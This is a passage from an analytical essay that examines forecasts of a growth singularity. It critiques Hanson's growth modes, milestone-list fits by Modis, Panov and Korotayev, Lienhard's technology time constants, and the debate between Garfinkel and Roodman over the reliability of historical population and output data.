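Roodman takes the infinity in 2047 as a sign that the economy is unstable over the long run and could speed up dramatically, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He does not treat the date as a literal forecast. In one simulation, he added natural resources that economic activity uses up. Output still took off, but this exhausted the resources and output then fell to almost nothing. The same kind of feedback can therefore lead to collapse after a similar history of growth.

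Roodman's main defence of his method is that including explicit random shocks in a model makes it possible to measure the model's failures. Von Foerster and colleagues gave a margin for their date and a typical error for their curve, but no probabilities for future population, so nobody could say how unlikely the slowdown of the 1970s was under their formula. Roodman's model has the advantage of assigning such probabilities, which allowed him to show that it missed both the Industrial Revolution and the slower growth since. The tests support his broader claim that growth has tended to accelerate over thousands of years, but they also give good reason to distrust the model's date.

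## Dates from a sequence of growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), divides economic history into growth modes, which are long periods of roughly constant growth. A hyperbola instead describes that history as one long acceleration. In Hanson's account, humanity has had three modes (hunting, farming and industry), and each grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a fourth mode followed the same pattern, world output would double every few weeks. This kind of forecast gives a date for the start of the next mode.

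### Two million years of data

Roodman credits Hanson with being the first to study output instead of population over such a long period. Hanson's series has 54 estimates of GWP, mostly from DeLong (1998). The unit is the number of people the output could support at bare subsistence. For the distant past, DeLong inferred income per person from how fast the population was growing.

Hanson kept these figures from 10,000 BCE onwards. For earlier dates, DeLong had relied on a single source from 1960, so Hanson substituted two newer estimates, which put the population two million years ago at about 10,000 and the population around 750,000 BCE at half a million.

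The estimated growth rate for almost the whole hunting era therefore depends on two population figures, 10,000 people two million years ago and DeLong's estimate of about 4 million in 10,000 BCE. That growth takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which matches the doubling time for hunting in Hanson's first model. If the population had still been 10,000 only 200,000 years ago, the doubling time would be about 22,000 years, and farming would have been about 25 times as fast as hunting instead of about 250 times.

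### Two ways of joining the modes

Hanson's first model adds several exponential terms, each with its own doubling time. A fast-growing term can stay too small to notice for a long time, but once it overtakes the others, the whole economy grows at its rate. The best fit has four terms and an average error of 1.8%. A hyperbola fitted to the same data has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

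A simple sum of growth modes makes each transition fairly sudden, but industrial growth built up slowly. The fit therefore includes an extra mode that doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903. Hanson finds this mode hard to interpret and thinks it is there only to slow the transition. Without it, the fit is visibly much worse.

His second model allows gradual transitions. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

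C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the simple sum. A higher value makes the transition more sudden, and a value close to zero makes it very slow. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, since the two competed for the same land and labour. He estimates it at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, and suggests that these two helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

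The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with weights proportional to x^a and y^a. With the fitted numbers, the weight on industry rises from 10% in about 1806 to 90% in about 2234, a span of about 430 years. The two weights are equal in 2020, which is therefore the model's date for the start of industry's dominance.

| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Starts to dominate (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Starts to dominate (CES) |
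|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | 34 million years | 550 million BCE |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The first row describes the size of the largest animal brains, not economic output. Hanson included it because a human economy could not begin until evolution had produced a land animal with hands and a large enough brain. He based this row on fossil estimates of body mass and relative brain size rather than fitting it to the GWP data.

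### From past modes to the next one

Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that the economy grows by a similar factor during each mode and that the doubling time shrinks by a similar factor at each transition. Each past mode then gives one possible date and one possible doubling time for the next one.

During hunting, output doubled 8.7 times in the sum model and 8.9 times in the CES model. During farming, it doubled 7.5 or 7.6 times, depending on the model. It doubled only 3.2 times during the unnamed mode, while brain size doubled about 16 times. The table gives the date at which the industrial mode would end if it lasted for each of these numbers of doublings.

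| Model and way of counting | Unnamed mode | Farming | Hunting | Animal brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, growth in output | 1963 | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, growth in output | none | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, doublings of the mode itself | none | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |

(The 2066 may be a misprint. The other dates in its row are 15 or 16 years apart per doubling, which would put this one near 2050.)

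Three of the ten dates have passed, and two of them, 1963 and 1976, had passed decades before the paper appeared. In the CES model, output had doubled more than 9.2 times under industry by 2000, which is more than in either earlier human mode, even though industry would not fully take over until 2020. Hanson therefore tried a second count, which leaves out growth during the transition and includes only the new mode's doublings after it starts to dominate. About 7.5 doublings of 6.3 years each, starting in 2020, give the 2067 in the last row. The second count uses the same data but makes the date based on farming 91 years later.

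Dividing the industrial doubling time by a past speed-up gives the new doubling time. In the sum model, the results are about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. In the CES model, which Hanson prefers, they are 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, output would double more than 22 times in a year, growing by a factor of about six million.

Hanson also describes how such a transition could look if, for example, its first noticeable effects came in 2041. The growth rate that year would be only 6% higher than before (3.18% instead of 3%, say). By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He says a transition starting at any other time would look much the same.

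Roodman notes that an endless series of such modes would lead to a singularity, even though each mode is exponential. If every mode lasted eight doublings and grew 150 times as fast as the one before, the first new mode would take about four months and all the later ones together less than a day. Hanson expects physical limits to prevent this. Even a mode of twenty doublings, at two years each, would last only forty years, and he thinks growth would reach these limits within a few decades at most.

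### How the forecast changed between versions

Hanson revised the argument and the forecast several times. In June 1998, his email announcing an early version, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), forecast the transition in about 50 years, with a new doubling time between one month and four years. That same month, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) used a different argument, about the supply of investment, and put the transition roughly 150 years away.

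The fitted modes, forecast dates and back-test all come from the web version of May 2000, whose abstract says that the next century may bring a doubling time of weeks. The December version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), keeps the same two kinds of model but gives a doubling time "measured in days" and adds that the evidence only "weakly suggests" this. In the May conclusion, Hanson wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, while a later version says only that it "could".

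### Testing the two models

Hanson back-tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, and the actual rise in his series was 37-fold. The CES model predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the start of industry's dominance at about 2060 instead of 2020. But it estimated an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years from the full data. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

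The sum model's result is impressive because, in the full fit, the 15-year mode became the largest term only in 1903. But this is one test from one starting date, and the mode was already under way, so the test doesn't show that either model could predict the start of a new one.

The rule for predicting new modes can be tested on the end of farming. Suppose a forecaster in 1700 had known the CES model's figures for hunting and farming. Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings, so the forecaster would have expected farming, with its doubling time of 909 years, to last until about the year 3230. That is 1,200 years later than the model's own date for industry. The forecaster would have predicted the new mode's speed much better, because the two earlier speed-ups imply a doubling time of about four or six years. This fits Hanson's view that the rule predicts timing less well than speed.

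The success on speed is weak, though, because the world economy has never sustained a doubling time of six years. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson still puts the doubling time at about fifteen years, slowly approaching six. The CES formula gives growth of about 5.1% in 2000 and 5.9% in 2026, as it rises toward 11.6%. GWP actually grew by 3.8% a year from 2000 to 2010 and by 3.6% a year from 2010 to 2019.

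Part of the gap may come from how the data account for new kinds of goods. A 37-fold rise in a century is 3.7% a year, compared with 3% in conventional figures for the same period, probably because DeLong's preferred series gives more weight to new goods. Adding 0.7 points to recent growth raises it to 4.5% in the earlier period and 4.3% in the later one. That is close to the sum model's 4.6% but still well below the CES model, and it isn't rising. So the CES model, which Hanson prefers, has done worse than the sum model both in his own back-test and since he published it.

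This also lengthens the forecast doubling time of the next mode. Starting from the actual doubling time of about 19 years, the same speed-ups give four to seven weeks instead of about two.

### What two transitions can show

Even a correct list of past modes would leave the forecast very uncertain. If the length of each mode is a random draw from a fixed distribution, as Hanson assumes, the next draw is equally likely to take any rank among the earlier ones. With two earlier human modes, industry has a one in three chance of lasting longer than both, and the data set no limit on how much longer. In the CES model, industry has already lasted longer than both when length is measured by growth in output.

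The same reasoning applies to speed. With three earlier speed-ups, the next has a one in two chance of falling outside their range, even if all of Hanson's assumptions hold. The three CES doubling times, between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, are therefore less precise than Hanson suggests when he describes them as a remarkably precise estimate. One of the three earlier speed-ups is from the growth of brains to the growth of an economy, so it may not belong to the same distribution as the others.

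The number of modes a forecaster counts can also change the predicted doubling time from weeks to years. In the sum model, the speed-ups into and out of the unnamed mode were only about 15-fold and 4-fold. Treating them as one gradual change gives a next doubling time of two weeks, while accepting them as real transitions makes one year or four years serious possibilities. A four-year doubling would not meet Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. Hanson also mentions earlier work that models the rise of cities as a separate transition. If there were more, smaller transitions, the typical speed-up would be smaller and the next transition would tend to come sooner.

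Hanson leaves open why growth modes change, though a good explanation would help to settle what counts as a mode. He suggests that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology, or that a larger economy may make more attempts at finding one. Either could explain why transitions depend on the amount of growth instead of the number of years, but neither implies that the required growth or the speed-up should be about the same each time.

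Roodman observes that a sum of exponentials implies that every later growth mode already existed among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago. The farming term, extended backwards, is smaller than the output of a single person before about 23,600 BCE, so it can't describe anything real that early.

More plausibly, a new mode starts as a small sector and keeps its own growth rate as it comes to dominate the economy. Hanson looked for such a sector in the past and found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, at a time when world output took around a century to double. He takes this as weak evidence that networks of specialists sharing knowledge drove industrial growth.

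Recognizing the next such sector in advance is much harder. Hanson found the journals only after he knew which growth rate to look for. Computer hardware was doubling every one or two years when he wrote, and the combined revenue of the leading AI companies has recently grown several-fold a year. But he points out that fast-growing parts of the economy almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them.

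### Hanson's later views and the replies

Hanson has kept to the general forecast. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he predicts that within a century or so the economy will shift, in the space of five years, to doubling every month or faster. A reader objected that this is hardly testable, because most people who had heard the prediction would be dead before it could be proved wrong.

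The post instead proposes a test against the past. If transitions resemble each other, growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour around 50,000 years ago. Hanson cites archaeological finds that support this. Stone-tipped spears turned out to be 200,000 years older than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained many objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they don't measure economic growth, and a gradual change fits a hyperbola at least as well as it fits a sequence of modes.

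Another Overcoming Bias post extends the pattern to other quantities. It predicts a doubling time of about a month, a main economic cycle of about a week and a typical group size of a trillion. One commenter asked what could keep the ratio between cycles and doubling times constant, since ice ages set the cycle for foragers, who could hardly have controlled them. Another called the method cherry-picking coincidences. Hanson apparently replied that he had reported every large correlation he could see. That answers the charge of hiding failures, but a search through many quantities will find some coincidences even if the searcher reports all of them.

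Others dispute whether the data show separate modes. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* plots a version of DeLong's figures by the size of the economy and finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to size, which is the hyperbolic pattern. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complains that this literature, including Hanson's paper, rarely measures quality of fit systematically. Hanson does report average errors, but he doesn't penalize models for complexity. Both of his have eight adjustable numbers, compared with three for a simple hyperbola, so some of the drop in average error from 10% to under 2% would come from flexibility alone.

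Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, gives a more favourable assessment in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. He thinks continuous acceleration is a reasonable though ambiguous fit to the past, and considers what would follow if it were wrong. He sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but if they do, he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. That extrapolation would still imply a dramatic acceleration this century, though growth might not reach physical limits until the next. He adds that history could have had continuous acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others.

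Cold Takes uses this mainly to answer people who demand extraordinary evidence before they will consider a break from steady growth. Two earlier breaks are enough to answer them, whichever curve describes those breaks, but are much weaker support for a date. Hanson's and Roodman's forecasts both point to this century, but they extrapolate from the same farming and industrial accelerations, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

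## Dates from milestone lists and technology trends

Another kind of forecast uses only a list of major events, such as the origin of life, the invention of writing and the steam engine, without estimates of population or output. The forecaster plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades, and the points lie close to a straight line.

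The forecaster assumes that the gaps between milestones will keep shrinking in the same way, and dates the singularity to when they reach zero. If each gap is half as long as the one before, infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time, as doublings do on a hyperbolic path.

### Kurzweil's plot and the dates drawn from it

Kurzweil's claim of 20,000 years of progress also relies on accelerating paradigm shifts, and he printed several of these plots in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). One of them uses milestones that the forecaster Theodore Modis derived from other people's lists. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis collected 302 dates from thirteen lists, including Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a museum timeline and a list by a Nobel Prize-winning biochemist. He sorted the dates into time buckets, making them longer further back in time and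 choosing them so that each held one cluster of events. The clusters became 28 "canonical" milestones, ending with the internet.

To estimate how much complexity each milestone added, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. The complexity added is then inversely proportional to that time, so the plotted values are calculated from the dates alone, without measuring complexity.

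Modis fitted two curves. In the first, each gap between milestones is about 2.1 times shorter than the last. The next gaps would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and all future milestones would arrive within about 25 years. The second is a bell curve, with complexity growing fastest around 1990 and later milestones in about 2038, 2083 and 2152. Modis preferred the bell curve because it fitted better and because the first curve would put all future change within one lifetime. But his confidence levels, 70% for the bell curve and 30% for the first, come from a standard test of fit, and a result of 30% is no reason to reject a curve.

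Kurzweil's own date of 2045 did not come from fitting a curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that Kurzweil called the pattern exponential, although an exponential has no singularity. Korotayev, who studies long-term history in Moscow, fitted Modis's milestones himself and found

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. The gap to the next milestone is therefore always about half of the time left until 2029.

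The physicist Alexander Panov had separately listed 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. He calculated that each period between them was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and that the series would end in 2004. Korotayev's method gives 2027 for the same list, so the fitting method alone moves the date by 23 years.

| Forecaster | Milestones | Date of singularity |
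|---|---|---|
| Panov | his own | 2004 |
| Modis, constant shrinkage | 28 from thirteen lists | about 2025 |
| Korotayev | Panov's | 2027 |
| Korotayev | Modis's | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | several lists, no fit | 2045 |

Korotayev thinks 2027 and 2029 mark roughly when acceleration gives way to a slowdown, and he does not expect infinitely fast change in either year. He compares these dates with the population singularity predicted in 1960. Population growth began to fall short of that prediction decades before the singularity was due. Panov later studied the slowing of scientific and technological growth.

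### A steady record that looks like acceleration

People remember recent events in finer detail than distant ones, and this alone can produce the pattern. Suppose that one great event happens every ten years for thousands of years, so that progress never speeds up. Someone in 2000 and someone in 1500 each list the events from 10, 20, 40 and 80 years before their own time, and so on, keeping one for each doubling of age.

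| Years before the list | Event listed in 2000 | Event listed in 1500 | Gap to next listed event | Events left out of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 1360 | 860 | 320 years | 31 |
| 320 | 1680 | 1180 | 160 years | 15 |
| 160 | 1840 | 1340 | 80 years | 7 |
| 80 | 1920 | 1420 | 40 years | 3 |
| 40 | 1960 | 1460 | 20 years | 1 |
| 20 | 1980 | 1480 | 10 years | 0 |
| 10 | 1990 | 1490 | | |

Each gap is half as long as the one before, so the next gaps should be 5 years, 2.5 years and so on. That puts the singularity in 2000 for the first person and in 1500 for the second. In both lists, each gap is exactly half the time left until the singularity, which matches Korotayev's equation with 2 in place of 2.054.

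A close fit is therefore no evidence against this bias. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a later version of his paper, Korotayev (2025) reports that his curve explains 99.9% of the variation in Modis's milestones, compared with 28% for an exponential. He takes this as a sign of a real law. But the invented lists would score 100%, and any list spread evenly over a logarithmic scale would score nearly as well. Modis's buckets spread his milestones roughly evenly on that scale.

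If the pattern comes from memory, the singularity should also fall close to the date of the list. Panov presented a calculation in 2003 that put the singularity in 2004. The other fits give dates within about thirty years of 2000, which is very close for records that cover billions of years.

Sagan's list shows that acceleration can disappear when the format forces more even coverage. His calendar compresses the history of the universe into one year, so each second represents almost 500 years, and Modis complains that Sagan seems to have named something for each second. Sagan's milestones over the last 5,000 years are all 400 to 500 years apart, so they show no acceleration, even though they cover the same history as other lists.

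Estimates of population and output show acceleration without relying on anyone's choice of events. Milestones add little to that evidence unless the person choosing them applies the same standard to every period.

### Whether the lists are independent

Defenders of the method reply that separate lists agree. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, writes that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently placed a turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev takes the lists seriously but rejects much of this claim. The Australian, Graeme Snooks, did not try to calculate a singularity, Kurzweil did not fit a curve, and Panov's date was 2004 rather than mid-century.

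Korotayev's comparison of Modis and Panov is better evidence. Their fitted curves are almost identical, although neither man knew of the other's work and they used none of the same sources. Most of Panov's sources were by Russian scientists. Few of their milestones match closely in the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, for which Modis has ten and Panov has seven.

But the lists differ most in their early milestones, which barely affect the predicted date of the singularity. Moving the singularity by 30 years makes no visible difference to a gap of millions of years, so the last few milestones determine the date. The lists are much more alike for the last 12,000 years. Both include agriculture, writing, the age of Buddha and the Greeks, the fall of Rome, printing, steam power and the middle of the twentieth century. Modis and Panov also made their lists at about the same time,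 so the memory bias would give them similar dates even if the lists had nothing else in common. Lists made centuries apart would be a much better test.

The thirteen lists behind Modis's milestones don't help much in dating a singularity either. Apart from his own, only Sagan's covers the twentieth century, and Modis considered its time resolution too coarse, so he took the recent milestones mainly from his own list. On Korotayev's curve, the gaps between these milestones imply different singularity dates: 2032 from the 125-year gap after 1775, 2003 from the 50-year gap after 1900, and 2042 from the 45-year gap after 1950.

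Modis also applied his method to a list of 13 events by Richard Coren. The bell curve peaked at about 1860 instead of 1990. Modis considered this very good agreement for such a short list, but an error of 130 years is very large for anyone trying to forecast a date this century.

Korotayev finds further support in the population formula of 1960, which has the same shape and points to nearly the same date. He cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that population grew about 2.8-fold between successive turning points, while the gaps between them shrank by a similar factor. The match would make sense if more people produce more inventions. However, when population follows a hyperbola, it grows by exactly the factor by which the time left until that date shrinks, so any list pointing to the same date would show the same match.

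### How the forecasts have fared

Modis revisited his first forecast twenty years later in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*. The constant-shrinkage curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he found that none had appeared. These dates match the original gaps if one counts from the internet milestone in 1995, which would put the end of the series around 2020. The update moved the bell curve's next milestone from 2038 in the first paper to about 2033.

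Modis later revised his forecast to account for AI. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone comparable to the internet and expects the next one around 2050–2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years before the bell curve had predicted one. The 28 years between the internet and AI are the shortest gap on his new list, while the 2002 curve implied that no gap would be shorter than about 38 years. He still expects a decline because the gaps have recently been shrinking more slowly, but he acknowledges that choosing milestones is subjective and calls the result a heuristic.

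The new list, which runs from the domestication of fire to AI, allows a rough back-test of the idea that gaps between milestones keep shrinking. In each row of the table, a hypothetical forecaster knows only the milestones up to a certain date and assumes that future gaps will shrink by the average factor so far.

| Last milestone known | Predicted singularity |
|---|---|
| Renaissance and printing (1513) | 2186 |
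| Industrial Revolution (1800) | 1995 |
| Modern physics (1903) | 1971 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor (1949) | 1980 |
| Internet (1995) | 2031 |
| AI (2023) | 2046 |

Three of the dates have passed, and adding AI to the list moves the latest one by 15 years. The test is also easier than real forecasting, because a forecaster in 1800 would not have had a list chosen in 2026.

Korotayev's curve implies four milestones between 1995 and late 2026, in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, but Modis counts one in that period. A defender of the curve could nominate the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 and the language model GPT-3 in 2020. The method rules out little because milestones can be chosen to fit the curve in this way.

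### Lienhard's time constants

Measurements of how well machines perform are a better guide, because they don't depend on anyone's idea of a great event. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, compared 14 technologies, using for each a quality that engineers had tried hard to improve. He estimated the factor n by which it improved in 30 years, roughly an inventor's working life, and converted this into a time constant:

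T = 30 / ln n

The time constant T is the number of years the quality takes to improve by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A quality that doubles in 30 years has a time constant of 43 years.

| Technology and quality | Period | Improvement in 30 years | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95-fold | 45 years |
| Steam power, efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5-fold | 33 years |
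| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86-fold | 49 years |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10-fold | 13 years |
| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–60 | 100,000-fold | 2.6 years |
| Computers, calculating speed | 1945–70 | 1 trillion-fold | 1.1 years |

Lienhard found a break around 1832. Technologies that began before then had time constants of about 40 years, with no clear trend. After that, the time constant halved with about every 25 years that passed before a technology began. Each technology's own rate stayed the same once it was established. Land transport, for example, kept improving at its old pace even after aircraft became faster. Lienhard suggests that in the nineteenth century technological advances began to speed up further advances, and links this to the rise of organized research.

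His trend has no singularity, because a time constant that keeps halving never reaches zero. But it implies that a technology that began in 2017, when researchers introduced the design behind today's language models, should double in quality about every two months. METR's time horizons for AI models double more slowly, even at their faster pace since 2024, but the length of a task may not be comparable to the speed of a vehicle.

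The evidence for the break is also thin. Only four of the technologies began before 1832, and new technologies may get more attention if they improve quickly. Some results depend on the choice of scale. Lienhard measured cooling by the inverse of absolute temperature, which rises without limit near absolute zero. On that scale, refrigeration improved about 3,700-fold between 1860 and 1933, but it improved less than fivefold when measured in degrees below room temperature.

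### Faster than exponential, with no clear date

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested for acceleration more rigorously. They studied data storage, transmission and calculation, measuring each by performance and by performance per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only record-setting results and allowed for the tendency of errors in nearby years to be similar.

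Nagy and colleagues' main curve includes exponential growth as a special case, in which Roodman's exponent B is zero. B was statistically significantly above zero in all six series, so the doubling times were getting shorter. This is compatible with Lienhard's finding that each technology improves at a constant rate, because the two studies define a technology differently. Nagy and colleagues followed data storage from punch cards through magnetic tape to optical disks, while Lienhard would have treated each replacement as a new technology. If each new technology improves at a constant rate, but faster than the one before, the series as a whole accelerates.

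A hyperbola fitted to any of the six series reaches infinity at a particular date, called a singularity, but Nagy and colleagues considered these dates far too uncertain to use. They also tried a double exponential, which Kurzweil had proposed, and a pair of exponentials with a single change of speed. Neither curve reaches infinity, so neither gives a date. After a penalty for extra parameters, the pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six series, while the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. The differences were too small to establish which curve was best, so the data show that information technology sped up, but not whether it did so continuously or in one step.

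### One series out of five

Cam Pedersen's blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) is a joke with a serious lesson about such fits. Pedersen, who calls the exercise "unhinged", fitted hyperbolas to five series about AI: scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major model releases, the share of code that an AI assistant writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The post includes a countdown to the resulting singularity, precise to the millisecond.

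When he fitted all five with one shared singularity date, the best fit was always the latest date he allowed. Straight lines fitted most of the data well, and a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is almost a straight line, so the fitted date only reflected the limit he had set.

Pedersen then searched for the best date for each series separately. Only the count of papers had a date that fit better than those on either side, a Tuesday in 2034. Removing that series from the combined fit moved the date to the edge of the range, while removing any other changed nothing. The series on AI-written code had just two data points, which a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit perfectly for any date. After a reader found three wrong test scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

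He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement accelerates. The fits don't establish this. Test scores cannot exceed 100%, and he plotted the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, so a straight line on that plot means exponential growth. His check is still useful for serious forecasts. Johansen and Sornette's population curve would barely have passed it, because the curve fitted almost equally well over a wide range of dates.

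## When past accelerations began

Forecasts based on history depend on when growth sped up in the past and by how much. Evidence about growth during the rise of farming consists largely of guesses about how many people were alive thousands of years ago. Britain has much better records of the Industrial Revolution, but economists still date the start of British growth anywhere from the thirteenth century to about 1800.

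### How researchers estimate early output

Estimates of early world output, like Roodman's for 10,000 BCE, multiply a population figure by an assumed income per person. Hanson (2000) explains that income is hardest to assume for roughly 1500 to 1850, when some people no longer lived close to subsistence. DeLong estimated income for that period using a linear relation between income and population growth.

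Many of the population figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which covers the whole world at intervals of a century or half a century. McEvedy and Jones gave figures for Germany before the late Middle Ages and for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, though they admitted that they had almost nothing to base them on. Their series for Burma starts in 400 BCE, but they had one count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards.

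Many of the atlas's growth rates look invented. Between 1500 and 1600, 16% of countries grew by 25%, and between the years 1 and 1000, 35% of countries have the same growth rate. Rounding adds more error. The atlas gives Portugal 900,000 people in 1400 and 1.25 million in 1500, which is growth of 39%. Under the atlas's rounding rules, the unrounded estimates could imply anything from 18% to 62%.

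A later database by the economist Angus Maddison takes most of its figures for early dates from the atlas. Maddison changed 23% of the country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. Agreement between the two sources is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

Some steps in estimating past population and output also assume what forecasters later use the data to test. McEvedy and Jones preferred a low world population for the year 1 partly because it fitted a smoothly rising curve. For many places, they seem to have judged how many people the local type of economy could support, which assumes a link between technology and population. DeLong's relation then assigns higher incomes to periods of faster population growth, so any acceleration in population becomes a larger acceleration in output.

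The world population estimate for the year 1 matters a great deal. The atlas gives about 170 million people for that year and 425 million for 1500, and a common estimate for 10,000 BCE is 4 million. The table shows what happens if the year 1 figure is too low by a third.

| People in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Doubling time, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
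| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,040 years |

With the higher figure, population growth slowed after the year 1 instead of speeding up. An error of that size is plausible, since even recent estimates of how many people lived in North America before Europeans arrived range from 1.2 to 6.1 million.

Forecasters don't always examine how the figures they use were produced. In a comment on *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano writes that he has not checked DeLong's figures much and does not know how DeLong produced them.

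### Garfinkel's test of steady acceleration

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), Ben Garfinkel checked the sources behind Kremer's claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

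Garfinkel fitted the equation

growth rate = a·P^b

where P is world population and b plays the role of Roodman's B. Kremer's claim implies a b of 1, while exponential growth implies 0. Garfinkel started with the earliest data and added later points one at a time. The estimate of b did not become significantly greater than 0 until about 1750, although it was significantly less than 1 well before that. With data up to 1700, his confidence interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5.

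This result depends on how much weight the earliest data get. The observations cover periods of very different lengths, so it makes sense to give longer periods more weight. When Garfinkel did this, b was significantly above 0 for most of the record. But this was mainly due to one observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, which roughly covers the first shift to farming. Without it, b was again indistinguishable from 0 until around the Industrial Revolution.

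Adding modern data makes b clearly positive, but a single jump in the growth rate would also make it positive. Suppose population didn't grow before 1700 and then grew by 2% a year. Growth would be zero while population was small and positive once it was larger, so the equation would give a b above 0 even though the growth rate had changed only once. Distinguishing steady acceleration from a single jump requires data from before the jump, which are the least reliable.

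Garfinkel also looked at archaeological estimates of regional populations, which researchers make by counting remains, such as bones and charcoal, radiocarbon-dated to each period. Many of these series show a burst of growth, which the researchers often attribute to intensive farming, followed by a long period of stagnation or decline. A later master's thesis from the same project found a similar pattern, with China's population roughly flat for thousands of years after farming began. This looks more like separate jumps than steady acceleration. However, the number of remains can also change because people start living differently or making different things, and Christiano doubts that the method can track population growth through such a change.

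Garfinkel also finds a one-off industrial transition plausible because farming and industrial economies differ in so many ways. Farming societies got most of their energy from plants and animals, moved goods and news at the speed of wind and horses, and did almost no organized research. He points out that potatoes and maize spread from the Americas after 1500 and probably caused much of the population growth that followed. In worldwide data, this one-off gain looks like part of a long acceleration.

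### Replies from Roodman and Christiano

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of b. Any b above 0 leads to a singularity if growth continues on the same path, and Roodman's own estimate for output was 0.55, so rejecting a b of 1 doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. His interval for b in the data up to 1700 includes exponential growth at one end and almost reaches Roodman's estimate at the other, so it provides little evidence against either.

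Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had not specified how random errors behave. A model that allows any kind of error can fit any history, because any gap between the curve and the data can be counted as error. Garfinkel agreed that he should have said in advance what result would support the hypothesis. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, since the Industrial Revolution had departed from what his own model predicted, but he knew of no simple theory that would produce such episodes.

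Christiano provisionally accepted that the population data from the year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. He thinks this removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration without adding any against it. He considers a series of three exponentials, as in Hanson's growth modes, the natural alternative. That model has more parameters, so each particular version of it had a lower prior probability. It also fits the period after 1500 badly, because growth rose over centuries instead of jumping.

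Garfinkel answered that an industrial transition lasting a few centuries would look gradual too, especially in world totals that combine countries at different stages. He also thinks the data after 1500 are too poor to determine the exact shape of the curve. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

They also disagree about how much each period should count. Under continuous acceleration, the growth rate should change noticeably over a doubling or two of the economy, however many years that takes. Measured in doublings, the years from 10,000 BCE to 1500 provide only about a third of the evidence, and the five centuries since then provide another third. Someone who expects a few distinct transitions needs the early data to tell whether growth was rising before the latest one.

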